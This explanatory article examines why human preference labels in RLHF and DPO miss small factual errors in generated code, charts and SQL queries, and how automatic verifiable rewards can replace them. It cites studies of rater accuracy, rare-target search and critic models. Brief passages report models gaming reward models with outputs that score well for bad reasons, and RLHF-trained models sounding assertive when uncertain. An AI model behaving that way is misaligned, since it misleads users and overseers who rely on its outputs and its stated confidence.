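# Why human preference labels miss small factual errors in generated code, charts and queries, and which automatic checks can replace them

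## Preference labels, reward models and small factual errors

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of writing. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In part of this later training, people compare outputs written for the same request and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more outputs like the ones people chose. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides later training into three kinds. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest kind rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer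 is correct.

RLHF suits qualities that a reader can judge by reading, such as tone or clarity. It is on weaker ground with a technical artifact, meaning a generated output that can be exactly right or wrong in its details: a program, a chart, a database query, a proof. The trouble comes from small factual errors. A small factual error is a local mistake that makes an artifact wrong but hardly changes how it looks or reads. "Small" refers to the visible difference only, and the consequences can be as large as you like. Three cases:

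- A bar chart has one bar drawn at 48 where the data table has 50. The axis, the labels and all the other bars are right.
- A loop stops one item early. Given the list 3, 4, 5 to add up, the program returns 7 instead of 12. It runs without complaint, and the only trace in the code is a stray "- 1" in the line that sets the loop's range.
- A database query has latitude and longitude swapped. A search for cafés around the centre of Paris (48.86 north, 2.35 east) becomes a search around 2.35 north, 48.86 east, which is in the Indian Ocean off Somalia. The query is perfectly valid, so the database runs it and returns an empty list.

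In all three cases the artifact renders or runs, and the error can be confirmed by checking the table, the sum or the map. This makes these errors different from an ugly colour scheme or a clumsy variable name, which competent people can disagree about.

### From a choice to a training signal

Researchers first developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early use on text, in which people picked the best of four responses. Most later accounts start from the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It begins with a model already trained to imitate human-written answers, then adds four steps.

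The first step is to sample two or more answers to the same request from the model. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine answers at a time, because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

Next, a rater compares them. A rater is someone the developers pay or ask to compare or score model outputs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked answers to some 33,000 training requests. Each comparison produces a preference label, a record that a rater judged one of two outputs to be better. The label doesn't include the rater's reason, so if she prefers one bar chart to another, the label is the same whether she noticed the bar at 48 or liked the blue.

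Raters also follow instructions about what "better" means, and those instructions may not put correctness first. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluations, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. Even with shared instructions, the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. That rate is respectable for open-ended writing, where taste plays a part, but it would be poor for a factual question such as whether a bar in a chart stands at 50.

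The third step turns labels into scores. A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give any output a score. Usually it starts as a copy of the language model, with the part that predicts the next word replaced by a part that produces one number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

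Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks output A over output B, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 95% if A scores 3 points higher. The formula can also be used to estimate the score gap from raters' choices. If three in four raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1, and if raters split evenly, it is zero.

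The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between scores. Adding 10 points to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so no particular score means that an output is correct. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". It is a rather severe approximation because, as *Lecture 8* from the lecture series accompanying Lambert's book points out, a single score has to represent helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and more.

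To fit the reward model, developers penalise it for each labelled pair by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model scores the correct chart 2 points higher than the chart with the bar at 48. The penalty is 0.13 if the rater chose the correct chart and 2.13 if the rater chose the other one. In the second case, the adjustment that follows narrows the correct chart's lead. The calculation doesn't use the data table, so the reward model learns to predict the rater's choice. It can do that about as well as raters predict each other. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of unfamiliar raters 69.6%.

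The last step trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find odd outputs that score well for bad reasons, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The quantity to maximise is

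r(x, y) - β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the request, y the answer, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how much drift costs. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 2.3β points, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and papers usually call the whole term the KL penalty.

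*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a language model when it drifts from its starting model. A reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither reason has much to do with small factual errors. A loop that stops one item early looks like ordinary code, and the starting model probably wrote such loops occasionally, so the language model can produce more of them without drifting far.

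### The same labels without a reward model

The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. The penalised objective above has a known best solution, which can be rearranged to give the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the request. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, and both answers respond to the same request, so that term cancels. The formula then expresses the rater's choice entirely in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and developers can fit it directly to the labelled pairs. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

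DPO's appeal is mainly practical. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler implementation and more stable training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which details how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models, reports that a DPO run took about 4 hours on one node (a machine with several processors), against roughly 28 hours on two for PPO. DPO makes less difference to small factual errors, because it learns from the same preference labels. If a rater picked the chart with the bar at 48, DPO raises the probability of that chart directly, without a reward model.

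### Rewards that come from a check

An automatic check is a procedure that a machine runs to pass, fail or score an artifact. Examples include running a test suite and comparing a chart's values with the source data. When training uses the result as the reward, instead of a score from a learned model of human preference, the result is called a verifiable reward.

*Tulu 3* introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its training objective is nearly the one given above, including the KL penalty, but a verification function v(x, y) replaces the reward model. The function returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise; the value of 10 was chosen in pilot runs and not tuned further. The roughly 30,000 training requests were school and competition mathematics problems, where a program compared the final answer with a stored one, and instructions with a constraint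 that a program could test. The gains were modest. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% in the model with 8 billion parameters and stayed at 93.5% in the 70-billion model. These figures are from 2024, and use of the method has grown a great deal since. According to Lambert, the whole industry made it a priority soon after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed what it could do at scale.

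Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that the team first planned to use the term "ground truth" rewards. The name did not quite fit, because a mathematics problem has one answer to compare with, but a check on code can accept many different correct programs. His example is a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. The check runs the function on 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 if the results are 0, 1 and 55, however the function is written. Some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed, so *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, defines the reward as a whole number from 0 up to some maximum.

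A pass or fail check records whether an output is right, while a preference label records which output a rater prefers. If two charts of the same table show a bar at 48 and at 30, and neither value matches the table, a rater who prefers the chart at 48 has done the job properly, but a comparison with the table would fail both charts. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is incorrect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists other advantages of checks, including that a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets a developer work out in advance what the reward will push the model towards. The guide also says that no such program exists for most open-ended helpfulness, where a learned reward model is useful.

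Preference labels can evidently carry some information about correctness, at least for mathematics answers and short programs. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports experiments that kept the training requests fixed and changed only the source of the reward. Replacing the rule-based verifier with a preference reward model made little difference to results on mathematics problems, but consistently lowered scores on code by a few points. The paper suggests that a strong preference reward model may itself encode some correctness. The experiments did not isolate mistakes that the raters had missed, so they do not show whether preference labels carry information about those mistakes. The reward model also improved the quality of open-ended answers, most of all when the training requests were ordinary chat, while the verifier left it low whatever the requests.

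### When the label has to carry correctness

RLHF relies on the reasonable assumption that people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. That assumption seems safe for a poem or a piece of advice, but less so for code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, says RLHF is "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". *Text2Chart31* (Pesaran zadeh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about plots, where raters may overlook small details that determine whether a plot is accurate.

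A preference label that is meant to reflect correctness can favour the wrong output when the rater doesn't see the error. For example, a rater might have to choose between two charts of the same table, one with a bar correctly drawn at 50 and the other with that bar at 48 but nicer colours. A rater who doesn't check the bar against the table will choose by the colours. The training data then records a preference for the wrong chart, and nothing in it distinguishes that label from one given by a rater who checked every bar.

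## Why a rater overlooks a small error

A rater who picks a chart for its colours may never have looked at the data table. Raters also miss errors they are trying to find, and the reasons differ for a chart, a program and a paragraph of text.

### Reading a value off a chart

Two statisticians at AT&T Bell Laboratories ran the classic experiments on how accurately people read charts. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked the visual judgements that charts call for. Positions along a common scale came at the top (two bars on the same baseline, for example), lengths and angles lower down, and areas lower still. They tested part of this ranking by asking people what percentage one marked value was of another. In one experiment the typical error was about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for positions, and 5 to 6.5 for lengths with no shared baseline. In another it was about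 2 points for bars and 4 for slices of a pie. (The published averages are on a logarithmic scale; these are the equivalents in percentage points.)

Later experiments mostly had similar results. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. People again judged positions more accurately than lengths and angles, and areas least accurately. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, found that people read positions and lengths most accurately. But when a group of marks appeared for a tenth of a second, a mark of a different length stood out only moderately well.

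Suppose the bar drawn at 48 instead of 50 is next to a bar at 80. Its height is 60% of the taller bar's, when it should be 62.5%. That difference of 2.5 percentage points is about the size of the error people make even when they read bars under good conditions.

On a chart 400 pixels high with an axis from 0 to 100, a bar drawn at 48 instead of 50 is 192 pixels tall instead of 200. The 8-pixel difference would be easy to see if the two bars stood side by side, but the chart contains only the wrong one, and its height doesn't look unusual. The rater can find the error only by reading off the value and comparing it with the data table. Rounding makes even that unreliable. Cleveland and McGill noticed that people tended to answer in multiples of five, and a rater who reads 48 as "about 50" will conclude that it matches the table.

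A bigger chart probably wouldn't help much. Heer and Bostock asked people to estimate the difference between two values on a 0 to 100 axis, using charts up to 320 pixels high, and found no significant gain in accuracy above 80 pixels. Gridlines did help. With a line at 50, a rater who knows that the bar should reach 50 could see that it falls short.

A rater who has two charts of the same table may notice that they disagree about one bar. How easily she notices depends on where the bar ends. According to Weber's law, people notice a difference in length when it is large in proportion to the lengths. Cleveland and McGill used the law to explain why a frame around a bar helps: the viewer can also compare the empty space above it. If the frame ends at 100 and the bar is at 98 in one chart and 96 in the other, the spaces are 2 and 4 units, so one is double the other. With bars at 50 and 48, the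 spaces are 50 and 52, so neither the bars nor the spaces differ by more than about 4%. A rater who spots the disagreement still needs the table to tell which chart is right.

People also miss errors when they can see the source table. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Each screen showed one table and one figure to check. They caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. After the first three tables, they spent an average of 48 seconds on each. A chart with twelve bars requires twelve such checks, although most would be quicker than finding a number in a company report.

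### Running code in the head

A chart at least displays its values. To find out what a program does, a reader has to carry out its steps in her head. Here is the loop that stops one item early, written in the programming language Python:

```
total = 0
for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
    total = total + prices[i]
```

The list 3, 4, 5 has length 3, so the range covers positions 0 and 1. Python counts positions from 0, so the loop adds 3 and 4 but not 5. Each step is easy, but the rater has to do all of them and know where Python starts counting.

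The line with the mistake doesn't look wrong either. The same line is correct in a loop that compares each price with the next, because the last price has none after it. A rater with some experience has probably seen it many times in working programs.

Trying out an example reveals an error only if the error changes the result for that example. For the list 3, 4, 0, the faulty loop and a correct one both return 7. Longer programs are harder to check this way, because a program that makes ten yes-or-no decisions in a row can have up to 1,024 paths, and the error may be on only one of them. Checking a query can also require specific knowledge. Some mapping software takes latitude first and some takes longitude first, so a rater can't judge the search for Paris cafés without knowing which order applies.

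All of this follows from how programs work, and we can't infer from it how often reviewers miss bugs. But contractors in OpenAI's study of model-written critiques did miss bugs in code they had agreed to review. A rater who ran the program wouldn't have to trace the code, but she would still need an input that exposes the bug.

### When errors are rare

People searching for something miss it more often if it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the 2005 experiment that drew attention to it, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect was much larger in a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.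 Players missed 8% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

When targets are rare, people seem to want more evidence before they report one, and to stop looking sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), however, found that many misses in the laboratory happened because people answered too fast, even though they had seen the target, and that people caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A rater can usually change her mind before she submits a choice, so the laboratory miss rates may overstate how often she overlooks an error.

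The experiments closest to a rater's job are about labelling medical images. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed 51.1% of them. The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several and take the majority, but here it made things slightly worse. If each of three people catches an error with probability p, and they judge independently, then the majority catches it with probability

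p³ + 3p²(1 - p)

Suppose three raters each have an independent probability p of noticing an error, and the majority decides the label. At p = 0.8, the majority catches the error with a probability of about 0.90, so voting helps. At p = 0.3, that probability falls to about 0.22, because two raters who miss the error can outvote one who sees it. Voting lowers the detection rate when p is below one half, so for errors that most raters miss, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

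If raters of model outputs behave like these searchers, they will miss a growing share of errors as models improve. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 charts contain an error and raters miss 7% of those, as in the 2005 experiment, so 35 errors go unnoticed. If a better model gets only 10 of 1,000 charts wrong and raters miss 30% of those, 3 go unnoticed. The number of errors has fallen by a factor of 50, but the number of unnoticed errors has fallen only by a factor of about 12.

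This is an inference from other kinds of search. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues tested workers who competed for prize money on a commercial labelling platform. The workers missed roughly 35 to 40% of cancerous cells when these made up 20% of the images. But they were looking at cells and had a definite target, whereas a preference rater may not be searching for errors at all.

### Confident wording

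Raters can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. The main evidence comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which studied 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were existing human-written examples. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, exceeding a chatbot's scope (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

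The researchers then used a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets weak weights to zero, to predict the overall scores from the errors. Each weight is the expected drop in the score when a text contains that error. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the request had much smaller ones. Four error types had a weight of zero, but they occurred in under 1% of texts, too few to conclude that people don't care about them.

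The regression gave factual errors a low weight, but it included only errors that crowdworkers had noticed. Their marks were also somewhat unreliable. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts independently of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their other judgements.

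In a further experiment, the models received hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 texts. The table shows the percentage of texts that each group marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

| Tone requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
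|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found that assertive texts were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain a factual error, but the crowdworkers thought they were about a third as likely. Length explains some of the real difference, because cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers concede that they were not strictly unbiased judges, but it is hard to attribute a gap of 2.2% against 24.6% to bias. They also varied the complexity of the language in the same way, which made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

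Assertive texts also got better overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, possibly in part because good answers come across as assertive. Llama 2, the one model in the study trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Because the models also differed in other ways, Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness.

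All of these models date from 2023, but newer work suggests that models can still sound assertive when they are uncertain. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true. They compared how assertive its explanations sounded with an estimate of its certainty, and found that the wording was often assertive when the certainty was low. They tested how people perceive assertiveness, but not whether it makes people overlook more errors.

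Unlike a chart, generated code usually comes with a prose explanation, whose style can influence a rater. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this to a wordy, chatty style. People still preferred the human answer more often than not, so the effect of style was limited.

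### What more time, expertise or pay would change

More time should help most with charts, where a patient rater can check every bar against the table. In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer were more accurate once Beck and colleagues had adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors, although the plain correlation was close to zero. More time helps less when raters miss errors because they are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to fix this problem, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms. Epping and colleagues likewise reduced misses by making half of the feedback images cancerous. Using this method for charts or code would first require examples with known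 errors.

Expertise helps when a rater needs specialist knowledge to see the error. Detection fell to 31% when participants had to understand emissions reporting rules to see that a figure was wrong. Someone who knows those rules, or the argument order of a mapping function, should do far better. Expertise doesn't seem to improve visual judgment. Cleveland and McGill found no difference in accuracy between people in technical jobs and people without technical training. Expertise doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also show it.

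Extra pay doesn't reliably make people more accurate. When Heer and Bostock raised the payment from 2 to 4 cents per chart, people finished more charts but were slightly less accurate. A bonus that Beck and colleagues offered to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. What the money rewards may matter more than the amount. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others.

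Changing the instructions is probably the easiest way to stop a misleading tone from swaying raters. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when they had to check for those errors first. Choosing raters who are sceptical of AI might also help, since sceptical participants let fewer wrong figures through in the emissions experiment.

Even a careful expert with plenty of time can't reliably read a value of 48 off a bar by eye. They would do better to look up the number in the code that drew the chart.

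## How often raters misjudge technical content

To measure how often raters misjudge technical content, researchers need examples whose errors they already know. Some run programs on tests to see which fail, some plant bugs, and some audit work that other specialists have approved. Each method covers different errors, so we can't simply compare or average the resulting rates.

### Choosing between a correct and a wrong program

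Raters were most accurate in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a set of test tasks called CodePrefBench. It includes 660 pairs of short Python programs. One program in each pair is a correct solution written by a person, and the other is a language model's attempt that failed extensive tests. Three developers judged each pair, drawn from a group of 18, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience.

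On CodePrefBench, the developers' majority vote scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on the 352 pairs in which one program runs faster, and 59.7% on the 207 pairs in which one program has a security flaw. The developers never reported low confidence for any of the three qualities.

A pair without a clear winner counts as half right in these scores. Taking the half points out again shows what the developers actually decided:

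| Quality judged | Score | Better program chosen | No clear winner | Worse program chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

When judging correctness, the majority seldom chose the wrong program, but it failed to tell the two programs apart in almost one pair in five. For security, it failed to do so in nearly three pairs out of four. For efficiency, the majority picked the slower program about one time in five, which is a problem for anyone who relies on raters' confidence. Ties do little harm if the people training a model discard them. But if the labelling form requires a winner, the rater has to choose for some other reason, such as neatness.

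Some of the mistakes involved a single detail. All three developers missed that one task asked for a count of only lower-case letters, a requirement the models in the comparison had detected. In another pair, one program failed only when the input was zero, and the developers couldn't tell which program was better. In a security pair, all three preferred a program that let an attacker run their own commands.

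The developers took their time, spending an average of 7.8 minutes each on a pair, or 23.4 minutes in total for three developers. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $6.10 per pair, based on California's minimum wage.

The developers still judged correctness much better than the language models of the time, the best of which, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 68.9%. Models have become much better at code since 2024, so that comparison is out of date, but the developers' score is still the best evidence that careful people can judge short programs.

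A single rater would probably score below the 84.9% that the three developers reached by majority vote. If they judged independently and never tied, each would have to be right about 75% of the time to produce that score. The test was also easier than real labelling in some ways. One program was always correct, so a developer who found a bug in the other could choose it without checking further. People wrote all the correct programs and models wrote all the wrong ones, so the developers may have recognised some of them by style.

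Liu and colleagues also removed the comments from the code, since comments can make faulty code seem correct. They tested the effect of restoring the comments only on models they had trained to pick the better program. One model's accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and another's fell from 59.5% to 53.3%.

The developers agreed less when asked which program they would rather use. Liu and colleagues drew on 309 programming tasks for this part and ended up with only 145 pairs on which the three developers' preferences did not conflict.

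McAleese and colleagues ran a harder version of the correctness test. They gave contractors pairs of model-written solutions to competition programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, and they could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. For the hardest problems, the researchers had to sample many solutions to find correct ones, so the failing solutions also came from a model near the limit of its ability. A score like 84.9% therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of the programs, and models now write much harder programs than those in CodePrefBench.

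### Finding planted bugs

A preference rater often has no correct program to compare with, because both outputs may be wrong. The main experiment by McAleese and colleagues is closer to that situation. It tested whether a "critic", a language model that writes reviews of other models' answers, could find more bugs than people do. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model.

Contractors created the test material by inserting subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. Each contractor then described the bug as if she had just found it in a review. She was also supposed to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not enforce this strictly. Other contractors reviewed the altered code without knowing about the bug. Finally, contractors who could see the bug's description judged whether each review had mentioned it, without knowing whether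 a person or a model had written the review.

The human reviewers reported a median of five years of Python experience. They spent a median of about 50 minutes per review, roughly seven times as long as the CodePrefBench developers spent on a correctness pair, and they could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs, as did ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training for the task. The contractors' method of choosing bugs favoured those that a model sometimes missed, which should, if anything, have helped the human reviewers.

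McAleese and colleagues read through the human reviews to find out why, and give three reasons, starting with the most important:

- The contractors made fewer comments than the models did.
- They sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, for example about a particular Python library.
- Some of the bugs were just very hard to spot.

The first reason partly reflects how the experiment was scored. Reviewers got credit for a bug only if they wrote it down, and a long list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. But a preference label has no room for a list, so a rater who stops looking after one or two problems would miss the same bugs.

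The study is especially useful because its reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models, but they consider this group representative of the people who produce such data.

The result is harder to apply to bugs that models write by themselves, because the planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder to find. A second set contained natural bugs in ChatGPT's code, but a rater had already found each one, so they were easier to find than average. Neither set included natural bugs that nobody had noticed.

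In a further test for such errors, the researchers took a large number of ChatGPT answers from the training data that a first rater had marked as "flawless", most of which did not involve code. CriticGPT reviewed them, and a contractor used its critique to recheck each answer in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When contractors rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

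The 24% figure for serious problems covers only the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it had reported problems in 100 of 1,000 answers, 24 of the 1,000, or 2.4%, would have had a confirmed problem. The comparison with 6% is also a little unfair, because CriticGPT selected which answers people reviewed again. The difference may come partly from it selecting worse answers and partly from its critiques showing people what to look for. A persuasive critique could also have led a contractor to confirm a problem that wasn't there.

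Contractors often disagreed about which of two code reviews was better overall, particularly for poorly rated code from real training data. They agreed far more about whether a review had mentioned a specified bug. They also agreed more about which review was better when the task included a description of a known bug. Finding the error therefore seems to be much of the difficulty, and people judge fairly reliably once someone has pointed it out.

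### Reviewing with a critic's help

If finding the error is the hard part, a critic model could point out possible errors for people to judge. McAleese and colleagues tried this by giving contractors reviews pre-filled by CriticGPT. The contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but they less often added their own.

On the natural bugs, the assisted contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. In direct comparisons, other contractors preferred the assisted reviews 60% of the time. Assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, and people mostly helped by removing false alarms.

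One problem with critic models is that they invent bugs. When CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program written by a person, it reported at least one fault that did not exist. Contractors who used CriticGPT included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints in their reviews than CriticGPT did alone, but more than contractors who worked without it. A critic that makes more complaints catches more real bugs but also invents more. The researchers could adjust how many complaints CriticGPT made, but they did not know which setting would give the best training data.

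They also did not train a model on labels from assisted raters, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better labels, but acknowledged that this could fail. If a critic repeatedly makes the same mistake and raters accept it, the mistake becomes a consistent bias in the labels. On the difficult competition problems, critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct program, although that test used an early version of the critic.

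A warning that a model wrote the code is much easier to provide, but it seems to help less. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked software engineers' eye movements during code review. The engineers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, but they did not review it more thoroughly. Some changed their approach, for instance by checking the logic specifically or comparing the code with the prompt.

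### Code that comes with an explanation

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) tested how well people spot mistakes in answers to programming questions. Twelve participants, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. They could run code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

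Participants failed to recognise a wrong answer in 39% of cases. All of them had tried out code from at least one answer, so being able to run code did not prevent these mistakes. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough explanations had made them believe a wrong answer, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between missed errors and familiarity with the topic, but with 12 participants they could have detected only a strong one.

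The study is too small to give a precise rate, and it tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, which made cruder mistakes than current models. In a larger sample of 517 answers, Kabir and colleagues found that more than half of the wrong answers showed some misunderstanding of the question. A rater who misses that kind of mistake could easily miss a smaller one, such as a loop that stops one item early.

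Participants rated the human answers as more correct and chose ChatGPT's answer only 35% of the time, compared with 39% in the 2023 version that Hosking and colleagues cited. Of the ChatGPT answers they chose, 77% were wrong, but choosing at random would already have given about 63%, because ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly.

### Mistakes in specialists' reference answers

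Experts with time to check also miss errors. Many benchmarks compare generated outputs with reference answers that the benchmark's users assume are correct. Specialists often write these answers and review each other's work, so several people have overlooked the mistakes that remain.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited two benchmarks in which each example pairs an English question with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An AI agent first examined every example by running its own queries on the database. Two researchers then checked the examples it flagged, and the whole team of four discussed any disagreements. The team also searched for more cases of the same mistakes and added errors that an earlier audit had found.

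One study found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from the BIRD Mini-Dev benchmark and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples that have public reference queries (62.8%).

These totals include ambiguous questions, which are a different problem from wrong queries. For example, one question asks for a doctor's diagnosis, but two tables have a diagnosis column. Jin and Zhu count 78 ambiguous examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 18 in Spider 2.0-Snow, some of which have other faults too. That leaves at least 185 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (37%) and 58 in Spider 2.0-Snow (48%) with a wrong query or wrong background information.

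One of the wrong queries is meant to summarize the weather around latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. The database function takes longitude first, but the annotator put latitude first, so the query searches around a point in north-western Ukraine. Other mistakes are just as easy to overlook. Four queries end a date range at midnight at the start of the last day, which leaves out almost all of that day. Three others treat the American term "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, when it also covers kindergarten.

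BIRD and Spider 2.0 had both gone through review. The BIRD team used double-blind annotation followed by an expert check. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of examples in a first round of validation and 5% in a second. The reviewers may have corrected fewer examples in the second round because they had already found the errors they were able to see, so the drop may not mean that few errors are left.

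Even people specifically looking for errors missed many. In the earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev, SQL experts at the company Arcwise found 161 of the 263 faulty examples now known, or 61%. Some of the other 102 may not be oversights, because the later audit may have applied somewhat different standards.

Jin and Zhu also took a random sample of 100 examples from the larger set that BIRD Mini-Dev comes from, corrected the 48 that needed it, and retested 16 query-writing systems on the sample. The accuracy of one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query turned a "wrong" answer from CHESS into a right one, and in 11 of those CHESS's query matched the corrected reference.

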